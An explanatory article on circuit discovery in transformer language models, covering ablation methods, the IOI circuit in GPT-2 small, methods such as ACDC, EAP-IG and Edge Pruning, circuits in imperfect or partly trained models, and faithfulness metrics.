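# Circuit explanations of imperfect neural networks: what they show and what can be guaranteed

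## What is a circuit, and how is one found in a trained network?

A circuit is a subset of a trained network's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a network's internal computations to try to work out what procedure it follows. Engineers do not write this procedure in advance. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers to improve the network's outputs, and engineers cannot read the procedure directly from those numbers.

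Trained networks also make mistakes. Some use crude methods that fail on unusual inputs, and some contain parts that lower the score of the right answer. An explanation of such a network should cover its failures as well as its successes. Whether a circuit can do this depends partly on how a circuit is defined and partly on what the methods for finding it are designed to preserve.

Most of the research is on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it is on a single transformer, GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. With about 117 million adjustable numbers, it is tiny by present standards, but researchers understand its inner workings better than those of almost any other language model.

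### A transformer as a graph

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. At each position it keeps a list of numbers, which starts as a representation of the token there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this list, the residual stream, as a running total to which each component of the network adds its output.

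The components are of two kinds. Attention heads move information between positions. A head forms a query at one position, compares it with keys from that position and earlier ones, and brings over values from wherever the match is best. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time and transform what they find there. If normalisation steps are left aside, the final state is a plain sum:

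$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{h} a_h + \sum_{m} b_m$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting state, $a_h$ the output of head $h$ and $b_m$ the output of MLP layer $m$. The network converts the final state at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Because the state is a sum, the input to any component splits into separate contributions from everything before it. This turns the network into a graph whose nodes are the heads, the MLP layers, one input node and one output node. An edge carries one node's output to a later node, and it can skip layers. A head in the tenth layer has an edge from every head and MLP in the first nine, and an MLP also has edges from the heads in its own layer. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov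 (2024) count 32,491 edges in it, treating the query, key and value of each head as three separate inputs.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. To run one, researchers run the whole network and, at every edge outside the circuit, put a substitute in place of the value that the earlier node would have sent. Hanna and colleagues write the input to a node $v$ as

$$\sum_{u \to v} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big]$$

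where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not, $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is the substitute. With every edge included, the formula gives back the full model. With none, only substitutes reach the output.

### What goes in place of the missing parts

Ablation means replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, and the choice of value affects the result. The usual example comes from indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Suppose one attention head's output carries the information that "John" has already appeared, and an experimenter wants to remove that information.

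Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. This is simple, but later components may rely on the head's usual output as a roughly constant input, so zeros can break parts of the computation that have nothing to do with names. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of sentences. If those sentences have the same form but three unrelated names ("When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to"), the average keeps the information that there is a name in each position but loses the information that one is repeated. Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other sentence, such as the original with the second "John" changed to "Sally". "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely continuations of that sentence.

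Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, explain why an average can mislead too. If a head's outputs all lie on the edge of a circle, their mean lies at the centre, where no real output falls. Resampling avoids this because it uses values from an actual run.

It also narrows what the circuit has to explain. The "Sally" sentence still contains Mary and John, so the substitutes still carry the information that those two names are present, and the circuit only has to account for the choice between them. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, that the substitute input largely defines the task. Circuits can depend heavily on the information in the substitutes. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that circuits found with patched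 values (values from another run) typically fail to reproduce the behaviour once zeros replace those values.

### A worked case: the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced by hand for indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Researchers still compare later methods against it. GPT-2 small does this task well. Over 100,000 sentences, it gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference (the correct name's logit minus the other's) was 3.56. Mueller and colleagues measured a lower accuracy, 92%, on their own set of sentences when the model could answer with any token.

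Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output, looking at each stage for heads that fed the ones they had already found. They used a method called path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence, replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and held all other heads at their original values. The change could then reach the model's output only directly or through MLP layers, so any drop in the logit difference measured that head's direct contribution. Path patching can also measure one head's effect on another's query, key or value. They found 26 heads in seven groups.

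| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the repetition |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the last token, pick up that signal and steer later heads away from "John" |
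| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly idle; take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |

The first five groups amount to a procedure a person could follow: find the name that occurs twice, rule it out, and output the other. The evidence for the last step is fairly direct. Name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. When Wang and colleagues fed names directly through the part of each of these heads that determines what it writes, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

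The middle step turned out to be odder than the tidy summary suggests. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in outputs from sentences where one or both signals were reversed or scrambled. The resulting logit difference was close to

$$2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

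where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is random. So GPT-2 small relies more on where the first "John" stands than on the name itself. With both signals reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, and the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers together, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to do the copying. They suspect the cause is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages spare capacity, but they did not test this. The backup heads are a loose group, made up of the eight remaining heads whose effect passed a threshold that Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. One of the eight mainly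 attends to and copies the wrong name.

The negative heads are of particular interest in a network with faults because they reliably do the opposite of what name movers do. Wang and colleagues speculate that this is a form of hedging, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a high loss in training. With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the full circuit has an average logit difference of about 3.10. Removing the two negative heads raises it to 4.07, which is above the full model's 3.56. A search that selected only for the right answer would therefore drop these heads and produce a circuit that does the task better than the network it was supposed to explain.

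This circuit consists only of attention heads, and all its tests left the MLP layers running. Ablating every MLP after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot perform the task on their own. The circuit recovers 87% of the model's average logit difference, but an average over mostly easy sentences can hide disagreement between the circuit and the model on the few sentences the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found a gap on those sentences.

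### Removing edges one at a time: ACDC

Tracing a circuit by hand in this way takes a lot of patching. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the choice of which edges to keep. People still have to choose the task and the substitute inputs, and interpret the edges that remain.

Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), begins with the whole graph and visits the nodes in order from output to input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one by one. It replaces the edge's value with the value from the substitute input, runs the model, and compares the resulting probabilities over the next token with those of the full model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

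$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)},$$

where $p$ is the full model's distribution and $q$ the circuit's. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they part. If removing the edge raises the average divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, the edge is gone for good. Otherwise it stays. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

The objective is thus to match the full model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Removing a component such as a negative name mover helps the correct answer but moves the probabilities away from the full model's, so the objective favors keeping it. Conmy and colleagues also tried the task's own measure as the criterion. On IOI this is the logit difference, and ACDC recovered the known circuit less well with it than with KL divergence. KL divergence also covers much more of the output. GPT-2 small gives the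 correct name an average probability of only 49%, so about half of the probability goes to other tokens, and the logit difference ignores all of these except the one wrong name.

In one test, the task was to complete phrases like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But its results depend strongly on the substitute inputs, and in one case they depended on the order in which ACDC tried the edges. ACDC must also run the model separately for each edge, which is slow for GPT-2 small and impractical for a network with millions of edges.

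### Scoring edges by gradients: EAP and EAP-IG

A cheaper approach estimates the effect of every edge at once. Training software already computes gradients, which give the rate at which an output changes as each internal value changes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply that rate by the size of the change that patching would make. In edge attribution patching (EAP), the score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

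$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L$$

where $L$ is a loss, for example the negative of the logit difference, and $\nabla_v L$ is its gradient with respect to the input of $v$. One run on the substitute input, plus one forward and one backward run on the original, yields scores for all edges. The method then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest scores, ignoring sign.

These scores are rough estimates. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that they explained only about 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to overstate those effects by a factor of about two. EAP still recovered the hand-found circuit better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this is because the ranking of edges matters more here than the accuracy of each score.

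EAP's errors do upset the ranking when an edge's effect has levelled off. Suppose that the correct answer's lead equals the value on an edge but cannot exceed 1, and that the value is 3 on the original sentence and 0 on the substitute. Patching the edge would lower the lead from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues fixed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. Their method averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs:

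$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the embeddings (the starting lists of numbers) of the original and substitute sentences. Five steps are usually enough. In the toy case, if the edge's value changes evenly with the blend, the five gradients are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.2, so the estimated drop is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. This is still below the true drop of 1, but the edge is no longer missed.

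Both methods normally use a metric that contrasts the correct answer with a chosen wrong one. EAP cannot use KL divergence from the full model instead, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero when the model is intact, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because its blended inputs move away from that point, and Hanna and colleagues tried both metrics with it.

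A task-based score can keep the parts of a network that hurt performance. Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score, so an edge that strongly pushes the model away from the correct answer ranks as high as one that strongly pushes it towards that answer. They note that keeping only the helpful edges would give a better-performing circuit but leave out components with a significant negative effect. The logit difference cannot capture an edge that mainly shifts probability towards a token other than the two being compared.

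### Learning a sparse mask: Edge Pruning

ACDC keeps or removes edges one at a time, and EAP-IG scores each edge as if the rest of the network were intact. In principle, neither handles backups well, because a backup's importance depends on what else is missing. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues instead search over all the edges together in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024).

Bhaskar and colleagues freeze the network's weights and attach to each edge a dial between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its ordinary value, at 0 it carries the value from the substitute input, and in between it carries a blend. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks, then adjusts the dials to reduce the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's, plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. The target rises during the run. Random noise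 and a clipping step drive most dials to exactly 0 or 1, and a final cut-off, for instance at 0.5, sets the rest to one or the other. They added a second set of dials, which switch off whole nodes, after finding that edge dials alone had trouble reaching very small circuits.

As with ACDC, the objective is to match the full model's output, and no term in the loss specifically rewards the correct answer. On a varied set of IOI sentences, the method matched the full model as closely as the next-best method did while using 2.65 times fewer edges. It also scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and found circuits for a logic task with about 1,550 of them (0.04%). The method needs more memory because the network has to keep every earlier output separate instead of adding it into the running state.

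No single method is clearly best. EAP-IG had the best average results in the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, which did not include Edge Pruning but did include another mask-learning method that came close. People now often combine the approaches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that used EAP-IG scores as the starting positions for Edge Pruning's dials, then averaged the results with other scores. The combination did better on several tasks than any single method. The methods above all start afresh with each new behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) instead trains an agent by trial and error to remove edges, with a reward for staying faithful to the model, in the hope that skill gained on some behaviours will carry over to others.

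## Can a circuit explain a model that is not good at its task?

In principle it can, because a circuit has to match the trained model and not the task's answer key. ACDC and Edge Pruning already work this way, with no reference to the correct answer. To see why a model's mistakes are no obstacle in themselves, it helps to keep three functions apart:

- $r(x)$, the ideal rule, gives the correct answer to input $x$. In IOI it picks the name that occurs only once.
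- $M(x)$ is the answer the full model gives.
- $C(x)$ is the answer the circuit gives with everything outside it ablated.

The argument then goes as follows.

1. Task performance compares $M$ with $r$. A model makes mistakes wherever the two differ.
2. Faithfulness compares $C$ with $M$.
3. The ideal rule plays no part in that second comparison, so a gap between $M$ and $r$ puts no limit on how close $C$ can come to $M$. The full model, counted as its own circuit, is perfectly faithful however bad it is at the task.
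4. A useful explanation needs a circuit that is much smaller than the model and still matches it. Whether one exists depends on how the network is organised inside, and accuracy alone does not settle that.
5. Where the model is wrong, a circuit that matches it must give the same wrong answer. A fully faithful circuit for a model that makes mistakes therefore makes mistakes too.

If a circuit and a model give the same answer on a share $a$ of the inputs, their accuracies differ by at most $1 - a$, because one can be right where the other is wrong only on inputs where they disagree. For example, if a model is right on 80% of inputs and a circuit agrees with it on 95%, the circuit's accuracy is between 75% and 85%. But similar accuracy does not guarantee high agreement. On a task with two possible answers, a circuit and a model can each be right on 80% of inputs and agree on only 60%, if their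 mistakes fall on different inputs.

Many faithfulness scores use the correct answer as a label, because computing a logit difference requires specifying which answer's logit to subtract from the other's. But the label is applied to the circuit and the model in the same way, so a circuit that matches the model perfectly still counts as a perfect match, whether or not the model's answer is correct.

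### What "not optimal" can mean

The most obvious way a model can be imperfect is by getting some answers wrong, as nearly every model in the circuits literature does, including those in benchmarks. Mueller and colleagues chose four models for their benchmark. When the models could answer with any token, Llama-3.1 8B got 71% of the IOI sentences right and Gemma-2 2B got 83%. Gemma solved 65% of the addition problems and 43% of the subtraction problems.

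A model may also be partway through its training. Much of the work on this uses Pythia, a family of open language models released with saved copies, or checkpoints, from 154 points in training. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied how Pythia models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects ("The keys to the cabinet are"). After 256 and 512 of the 143,000 training steps, the models always preferred the singular verb, which is right half the time on a balanced set of sentences. Yao and colleagues give credit only when a model gets both the singular and the plural version of a sentence right, so every model scored below 2%.

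A model can also score well with a crude method. At the end of training, Pythia-1B gets 94.8% of these sentence pairs right, and its errors involve sentences like "The key to the cabinets", where the noun nearer the verb differs in number from the subject. Yao and colleagues suspect that the model sometimes makes the verb agree with the nearer noun. A test without such sentences would have shown no errors. Models may learn cruder methods first. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares the features that models use for grammatical tasks at different checkpoints. Early features mainly pick out word forms such as suffixes and irregular plurals, while later ones respond more to syntax and meaning.

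A network can contain parts that work against the right answer, like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The circuit Yao and colleagues found in the fully trained Pythia-1B includes "anti-agreement" neurons, which seem to oppose the correct verb. Such parts need not cause errors, because the rest of the network may outweigh them on every input.

Components that look like defects may do some good. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested three models with three to four billion parameters. Each prompt listed example sentences with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a new sentence to label. About two dozen attention heads in Qwen3-4B lowered the score of whichever label had appeared last. Ablating these "brakes" nearly tripled the average lead of the correct label, but it also left the model biased towards the most recent label.

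Whether a part opposes the right answer also depends on the model it is in. Copy suppression heads lower the score of words that have already appeared and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of the correct name. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that the same type of head helps in Pythia models, because it mostly lowers the score of the wrong name, which has appeared twice.

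### A toy model that is right 80% of the time

A small example shows how a circuit can be better at the task than its model and, for that reason, a worse explanation of it. Take ten equally common inputs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model gives whichever answer has the higher logit. Its logit difference is the sum of a sound part and an interfering part:

$$d(x) = (0.6 + 1.4) + g(x)$$

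The sound part has two components, which add 0.6 and 1.4 to the logit difference on every input. The interfering part $g(x)$ is −1 on eight of the ten inputs and −3 on the other two. This makes the full model's logit difference +1 on eight inputs and −1 on two, so the model is right on 80% of inputs. Suppose also that an ablated part contributes zero.

| Circuit | Logit difference on the eight inputs | Logit difference on the two inputs | Right answers | Same answer as the model |
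|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound part only | +2 | +2 | 100% | 80% |
| Interfering part only | −1 | −3 | 0% | 20% |
| Both parts | +1 | −1 | 80% | 100% |

A search for only what produces right answers would find the sound part and miss the interference. Anyone who took the sound part for the whole mechanism would expect the model never to fail. Including the interference explains the two failures, where it rises from 1 to 3 and exceeds the sound part's contribution of 2. It also explains why the model's lead on the inputs it gets right is half what the sound part alone would give. The next step would be to find out what the two failing inputs have in common that raises the interference.

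In real networks, later components respond to earlier ones, so contributions do not simply add up, and ablating one component can activate a backup. But the pattern does occur, as with the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

### The case for studying only what a model does well

Many researchers still restrict circuit work to tasks that the model can do. Mueller and colleagues write that a mechanistic analysis is generally meaningful only if the model performs the task well, and that it should do well on the substitute inputs too. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, also give each model only tasks on which it has reasonable accuracy. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared the circuits for ten language tasks in five models. They left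 out social reasoning because language models are generally poor at it. They write that if a model cannot solve a task, "there may not be any task behavior to localize".

If a model prefers "is" after both "The key" and "The keys", patching values from one prompt into the other may hardly change the output. Every edge then gets a score near zero, and the ranking of edges will be mostly noise. A method set to keep the top 1,000 edges will still return 1,000 edges that look like a circuit.

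The usual scores also become unstable in this situation. For example, Yao and colleagues measure how far patching a component shifts the model's verb preference, as a fraction of the shift from changing the subject. If changing the subject barely shifts the preference, the denominator is close to zero. Many faithfulness scores have the same problem because they divide by the gap between the full model's performance and its performance on substitute values.

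Circuit names can also mislead. A circuit is usually named after its task, but "the subtraction circuit" suggests a procedure for subtracting, which a model that gets most subtractions wrong may not have. For some purposes, it is sensible to study only tasks the model does well. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle wanted to know whether language models keep grammatical skills separate from skills like reasoning, and a circuit for a skill the model lacks would not have helped them find out.

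### Defining the behaviour by the model's own answers

Researchers can answer this objection by defining the behaviour as what the model does instead of what it should do. They would run the model on a set of inputs and take its outputs as the target. They would pick substitute inputs that change the model's answer, whether or not the correct answer also changes. They would then search for a circuit in the usual way and check that it gives the same answers as the model on new inputs, including the wrong answers.

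A circuit can explain a model that is bad at its task whenever the model's mistakes are regular. On a task with two possible answers, a model that is right 20% of the time is as far from random guessing as one that is right 80% of the time. Rai and colleagues say that circuit study makes sense only for behaviours that a model "reliably exhibits". A model can reliably make a mistake, so their accuracy filter is stricter than this reason requires.

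*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, which go through a phase of training in which they do worse than chance at choosing between names. The paper attributes this to the models already copying the repeated name, which hurts their accuracy on this task, while suppressing it only weakly. The researchers tested for copying by replacing the outputs of selected attention heads and changing which name the heads had available to copy. Other models, including OLMo and two versions of GPT-2, show similar dips, but the paper does not establish that they have the same cause or explain why copying develops first. An accuracy filter would have excluded the Pythia checkpoints, even though their failure turned out to have a fairly simple mechanism.

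The Pythia models that always choose the singular verb are a harder case. Their behaviour is perfectly regular, so there should be a mechanism behind it. But the usual contrast between singular and plural subjects will not reveal that mechanism, because these models' choice of verb does not depend on the subject. A researcher would need a different contrast, for instance between contexts that call for a verb and contexts that do not. The result would be a circuit for preferring "is" to "are", which would explain what these models do but would not be an agreement circuit.

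The two camps disagree less than their statements suggest, because even researchers who insist on a capable model want the circuit to include the parts that hurt its performance. In the 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues again keep edges that harm performance, and they treat a circuit that outperforms its model as a sign that opposing edges are missing. Mueller and colleagues have a separate metric for explaining everything a model does on a task, desirable or not. The camps still disagree about whether circuits are worth looking for in a model that mostly fails, and the answer seems to depend on the kind of failure.

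### When the model's own answers are not enough

A model's failures are hard to explain with a circuit when its output is near-random. "Random" here means that the answers follow no identifiable feature of the input, since a transformer always computes the same scores for the same input. Often the competing answers have almost equal scores. If one answer leads by 0.05, leaving out edges that contribute a total of 0.1 to that lead can reverse the answer. A small circuit will therefore often disagree with the model, and a circuit large enough to match it may include most of the network.

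Li and Subramani (2026) had a related difficulty in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They took ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and measured how much accuracy fell when they ablated each task's circuit, compared with an equally large random set of components. For most of training, the results on addition and on two kinds of multiple-choice question were hard to interpret because accuracy was near chance and had little room to fall. This is partly a problem with using accuracy as the measure. A model that answers "A" to every four-choice question has the same chance-level accuracy as one whose answers have no pattern, but its behaviour is stable, and comparing its answers before and after an ablation would show whether the ablation disrupted that behaviour.

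The reply also fails when a model's mistakes have many unrelated causes. In the toy example, one interfering part accounts for both failures. Suppose instead that a model fails on 2,000 of 10,000 inputs and a different component causes each failure. A circuit that reproduced every failure would need all 2,000 components. It would be faithful, but it would only be a list of exceptions and wouldn't help with the next failure. Rai and colleagues showed that a single circuit can merge several distinct mechanisms and still score well on faithfulness, so the score doesn't reveal this problem. A practical check is to find a circuit on one set of inputs and see whether it predicts the model's mistakes on another.

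### Circuits in partly trained models

Checkpoints let researchers study the same network while it is still imperfect and after it has improved. Tigges and colleagues did this with Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using all 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. Their four tasks were IOI, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, completing a date range with a later year, and subject–verb agreement, with 70 to 200 examples each. At every checkpoint, they scored the edges with EAP-IG and looked for the smallest circuit, with at most 5% of the edges, that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

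Models of different sizes tended to learn a task, and form the attention heads it depends on, after about the same amount of text. Name mover heads, for example, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the IOI behaviour appeared or just before. Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, one head began moving names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but other heads took over and performance held up.

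To see whether the method changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues identified the IOI circuit of the fully trained Pythia-160M. It has the same three stages as the circuit in GPT-2 small, though copy suppression heads help the name movers in the last stage. For each stage, they divided the effect of the heads with the expected role by the effect of all heads that could act at that point. These shares stayed fairly steady across checkpoints and in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final stage. Pythia-160M's circuit lacks the duplicate token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

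This is good evidence that a circuit found in a partly trained model can remain informative as training continues. It is weaker evidence about models that fail, because the comparison of stages begins only once every type of head is present, when the model has largely acquired the task. Tigges and colleagues consider circuits from earlier checkpoints, where performance is poor, "generally not meaningful". Their analysis of the stages also included only heads whose removal lowered the logit difference, which leaves out heads that work against the right answer. A circuit can keep 80% of the model's average performance without reproducing its mistakes. The check on the algorithm covers only one task in one family of models.

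Later studies found that circuits changed more while performance stayed fairly stable. Yao and colleagues followed subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten versions of Pythia-410M, each trained with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in a training run). The ten versions had a median accuracy of 96.9% by step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, and 91.7% at the end. The circuits kept changing over this period. In Pythia-1B, two attention heads in the last layer at first carried almost all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, but by step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end. Two checkpoints can therefore do about equally well at a task with different circuits, so accuracy is a poor guide to which circuit a model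 uses.

The number of neurons needed to control agreement generally fell as training went on. In two of the ten versions, though, it rose sharply again when training loss suddenly jumped, meaning the circuit became more diffuse. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by how strongly they support the correct verb, so this count does not measure how the opposing neurons change.

Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-1B to 18 neurons and one attention head. Setting these components to their values from the sentence with the other subject shifted the model's verb preference 83% as much as changing the subject itself would. They do not present this as the complete mechanism, and they did not run the circuit with the rest of the network ablated. It is therefore unknown whether these 19 components on their own would also produce the wrong verb after "The key to the cabinets"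 in the cases where Pythia-1B does.

A circuit's importance can also change very late in training. In OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani compared ablating a large IOI circuit, drawn from the top 30% of components, with ablating a random set of the same size. At checkpoints from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating the random set did, by 50 to 70% of the model's original accuracy. After a short final stage on curated data, the difference was only 9 to 13%. A circuit found at one checkpoint may therefore need to be retested after further training, even on a task that the model learned long before.

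## How is a circuit's faithfulness measured, and against what?

Most studies express faithfulness as a ratio, which places the circuit on a scale between the full model and a version of the model with every component ablated:

$$F = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a measure of behaviour, usually the logit difference, averaged over a set of inputs. Its value is $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(C)$ when the circuit runs with substitutes in place of everything else, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the empty circuit, where only substitutes reach the output. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the model's average, and a score of 0 means it does no more than the substitutes alone.

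The meaning of a score between 0 and 1 depends on the substitutes. In IOI, changing the second "John" to "Sally" leaves the model with no preference between Mary and John, so $m(\varnothing)$ is close to zero and a circuit that scores 0.5 has about half the model's preference. In subject–verb agreement, the usual substitute for "The keys" is "The key", which makes the model favour the singular verb form. If the model's logit difference is +2 and the empty circuit's is −2, a circuit that scores 0.5 has a logit difference of zero, so it favours neither form.

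### Unstable scores for weak models

The denominator shrinks as the model gets worse at the task, so the same error changes the score more. Suppose the baseline is zero and sampling error raises a circuit's measured logit difference by 0.1. If the model's logit difference is 3.56, as for GPT-2 small on IOI, the error adds 0.03 to the score. If the model's logit difference is 0.6, the error adds 0.17, and if it is 0.05, the error adds 2.

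The faithfulness ratio still works for a model that is reliably wrong, because the denominator is negative but far from zero. A circuit scores 1 if it favours the wrong answer as strongly as the model does. With a baseline of zero, the ratio stops being meaningful when the model's average logit difference is near zero, which can happen even if the model has strong preferences on individual inputs. For example, a model with a logit difference of +3 on half the inputs and −3 on the other half has an average of zero, so its circuits have no defined score.

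Researchers have dealt with this in ways that suit capable models. For a task on naming the category a word belongs to, Hanna and colleagues kept only inputs on which GPT-2 small's probability for correct answers exceeded its probability for wrong ones by at least 0.1. This steadies the score but excludes every input the model gets wrong. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, marks the score as invalid if the denominator is close to zero or has the wrong sign. This is a sensible safeguard, but it also rules out models that are reliably wrong. An alternative is to subtract the logit of the model's less preferred answer from that of its preferred answer, whichever is correct. The model's value is then positive on every input, and the average of these values is the model's average margin between the two answers.

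### Scores above 1

A circuit can also score well above 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied how Pythia-70m continues sentences that start out ambiguous. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma if the politician signed the bill, or with "was" if "the bill" starts a new clause. Their circuit consisted of 65 features, patterns of activity that a separately trained network picks out of the model's internal states. It scored 3.48, so it moved the logit difference about three and a half times as far from the baseline as the full model did.

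Hanna and Mueller kept features that push in either direction, but concluded that the circuit probably lacked many that favour the comma. As they lowered the threshold for including a feature, the score moved unevenly towards 1, and it came close only with many hundreds of features. A circuit for a different kind of sentence ("The guitarist knew the song") scored only 0.20. Their formula averages one ratio per sentence, and there were only 24 sentences of each kind, so a few small denominators may also have contributed to the score of 3.48.

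In the toy model from the previous section, we know what causes a high score. The full model's logit difference averages 0.6, and the empty circuit's is 0. The sound part alone has a logit difference of 2 on every input, so it scores 2 / 0.6 = 3.33. The score exceeds 1 entirely because the circuit leaves out the interfering part.

However, a circuit can score 1 and still be missing parts of the model. The component that adds 0.6 on every input scores exactly 1.0 on its own, yet it favours the right answer on all ten inputs, including the two the model gets wrong. It scores 1.0 because the parts it leaves out, a component that adds 1.4 and an interfering part that averages −1.4, cancel over the ten inputs.

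### Helping the task or matching the model: CPR and CMD

Whether 3.33 is a good score depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two different aims: to find the parts that help a model do a task, and to find every part with a strong effect on it, helpful or not. Their benchmark, MIB, has a separate metric for each. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method returns when it may keep a share $k$ of the edges, the integrated circuit performance ratio is

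$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\, dk$$

and the integrated circuit–model distance is

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - F(C_k)\right| dk$$

CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, and lower is better. Mueller and colleagues estimate both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, so the results do not depend on one arbitrary cut-off.

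CMD suits an imperfect model better than CPR because it penalises a circuit for outperforming the model. Suppose the toy model's three components are equal in size. One method adds the helpful components first (1.4, then 0.6, then the interfering one), and its circuits score 2.33, 3.33 and 1. Another adds the interfering component before the 0.6 one, and its circuits score 2.33, 0 and 1. With the empty circuit included, the trapezoid rule gives the first method a CPR of 2.06 and a CMD of 1.39, and the second 0.94 on both. CPR therefore favours the first method, while CMD, for which lower is better, favours the second, which finds the interference sooner.

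The same reversal happens with real models. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares its own circuit-finding method with Matryoshka Attribution on twelve model-task combinations from MIB. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the model. But its 1 − CMD scores summed to 1.0 over the twelve combinations, compared with 9.1 for the paper's own method.

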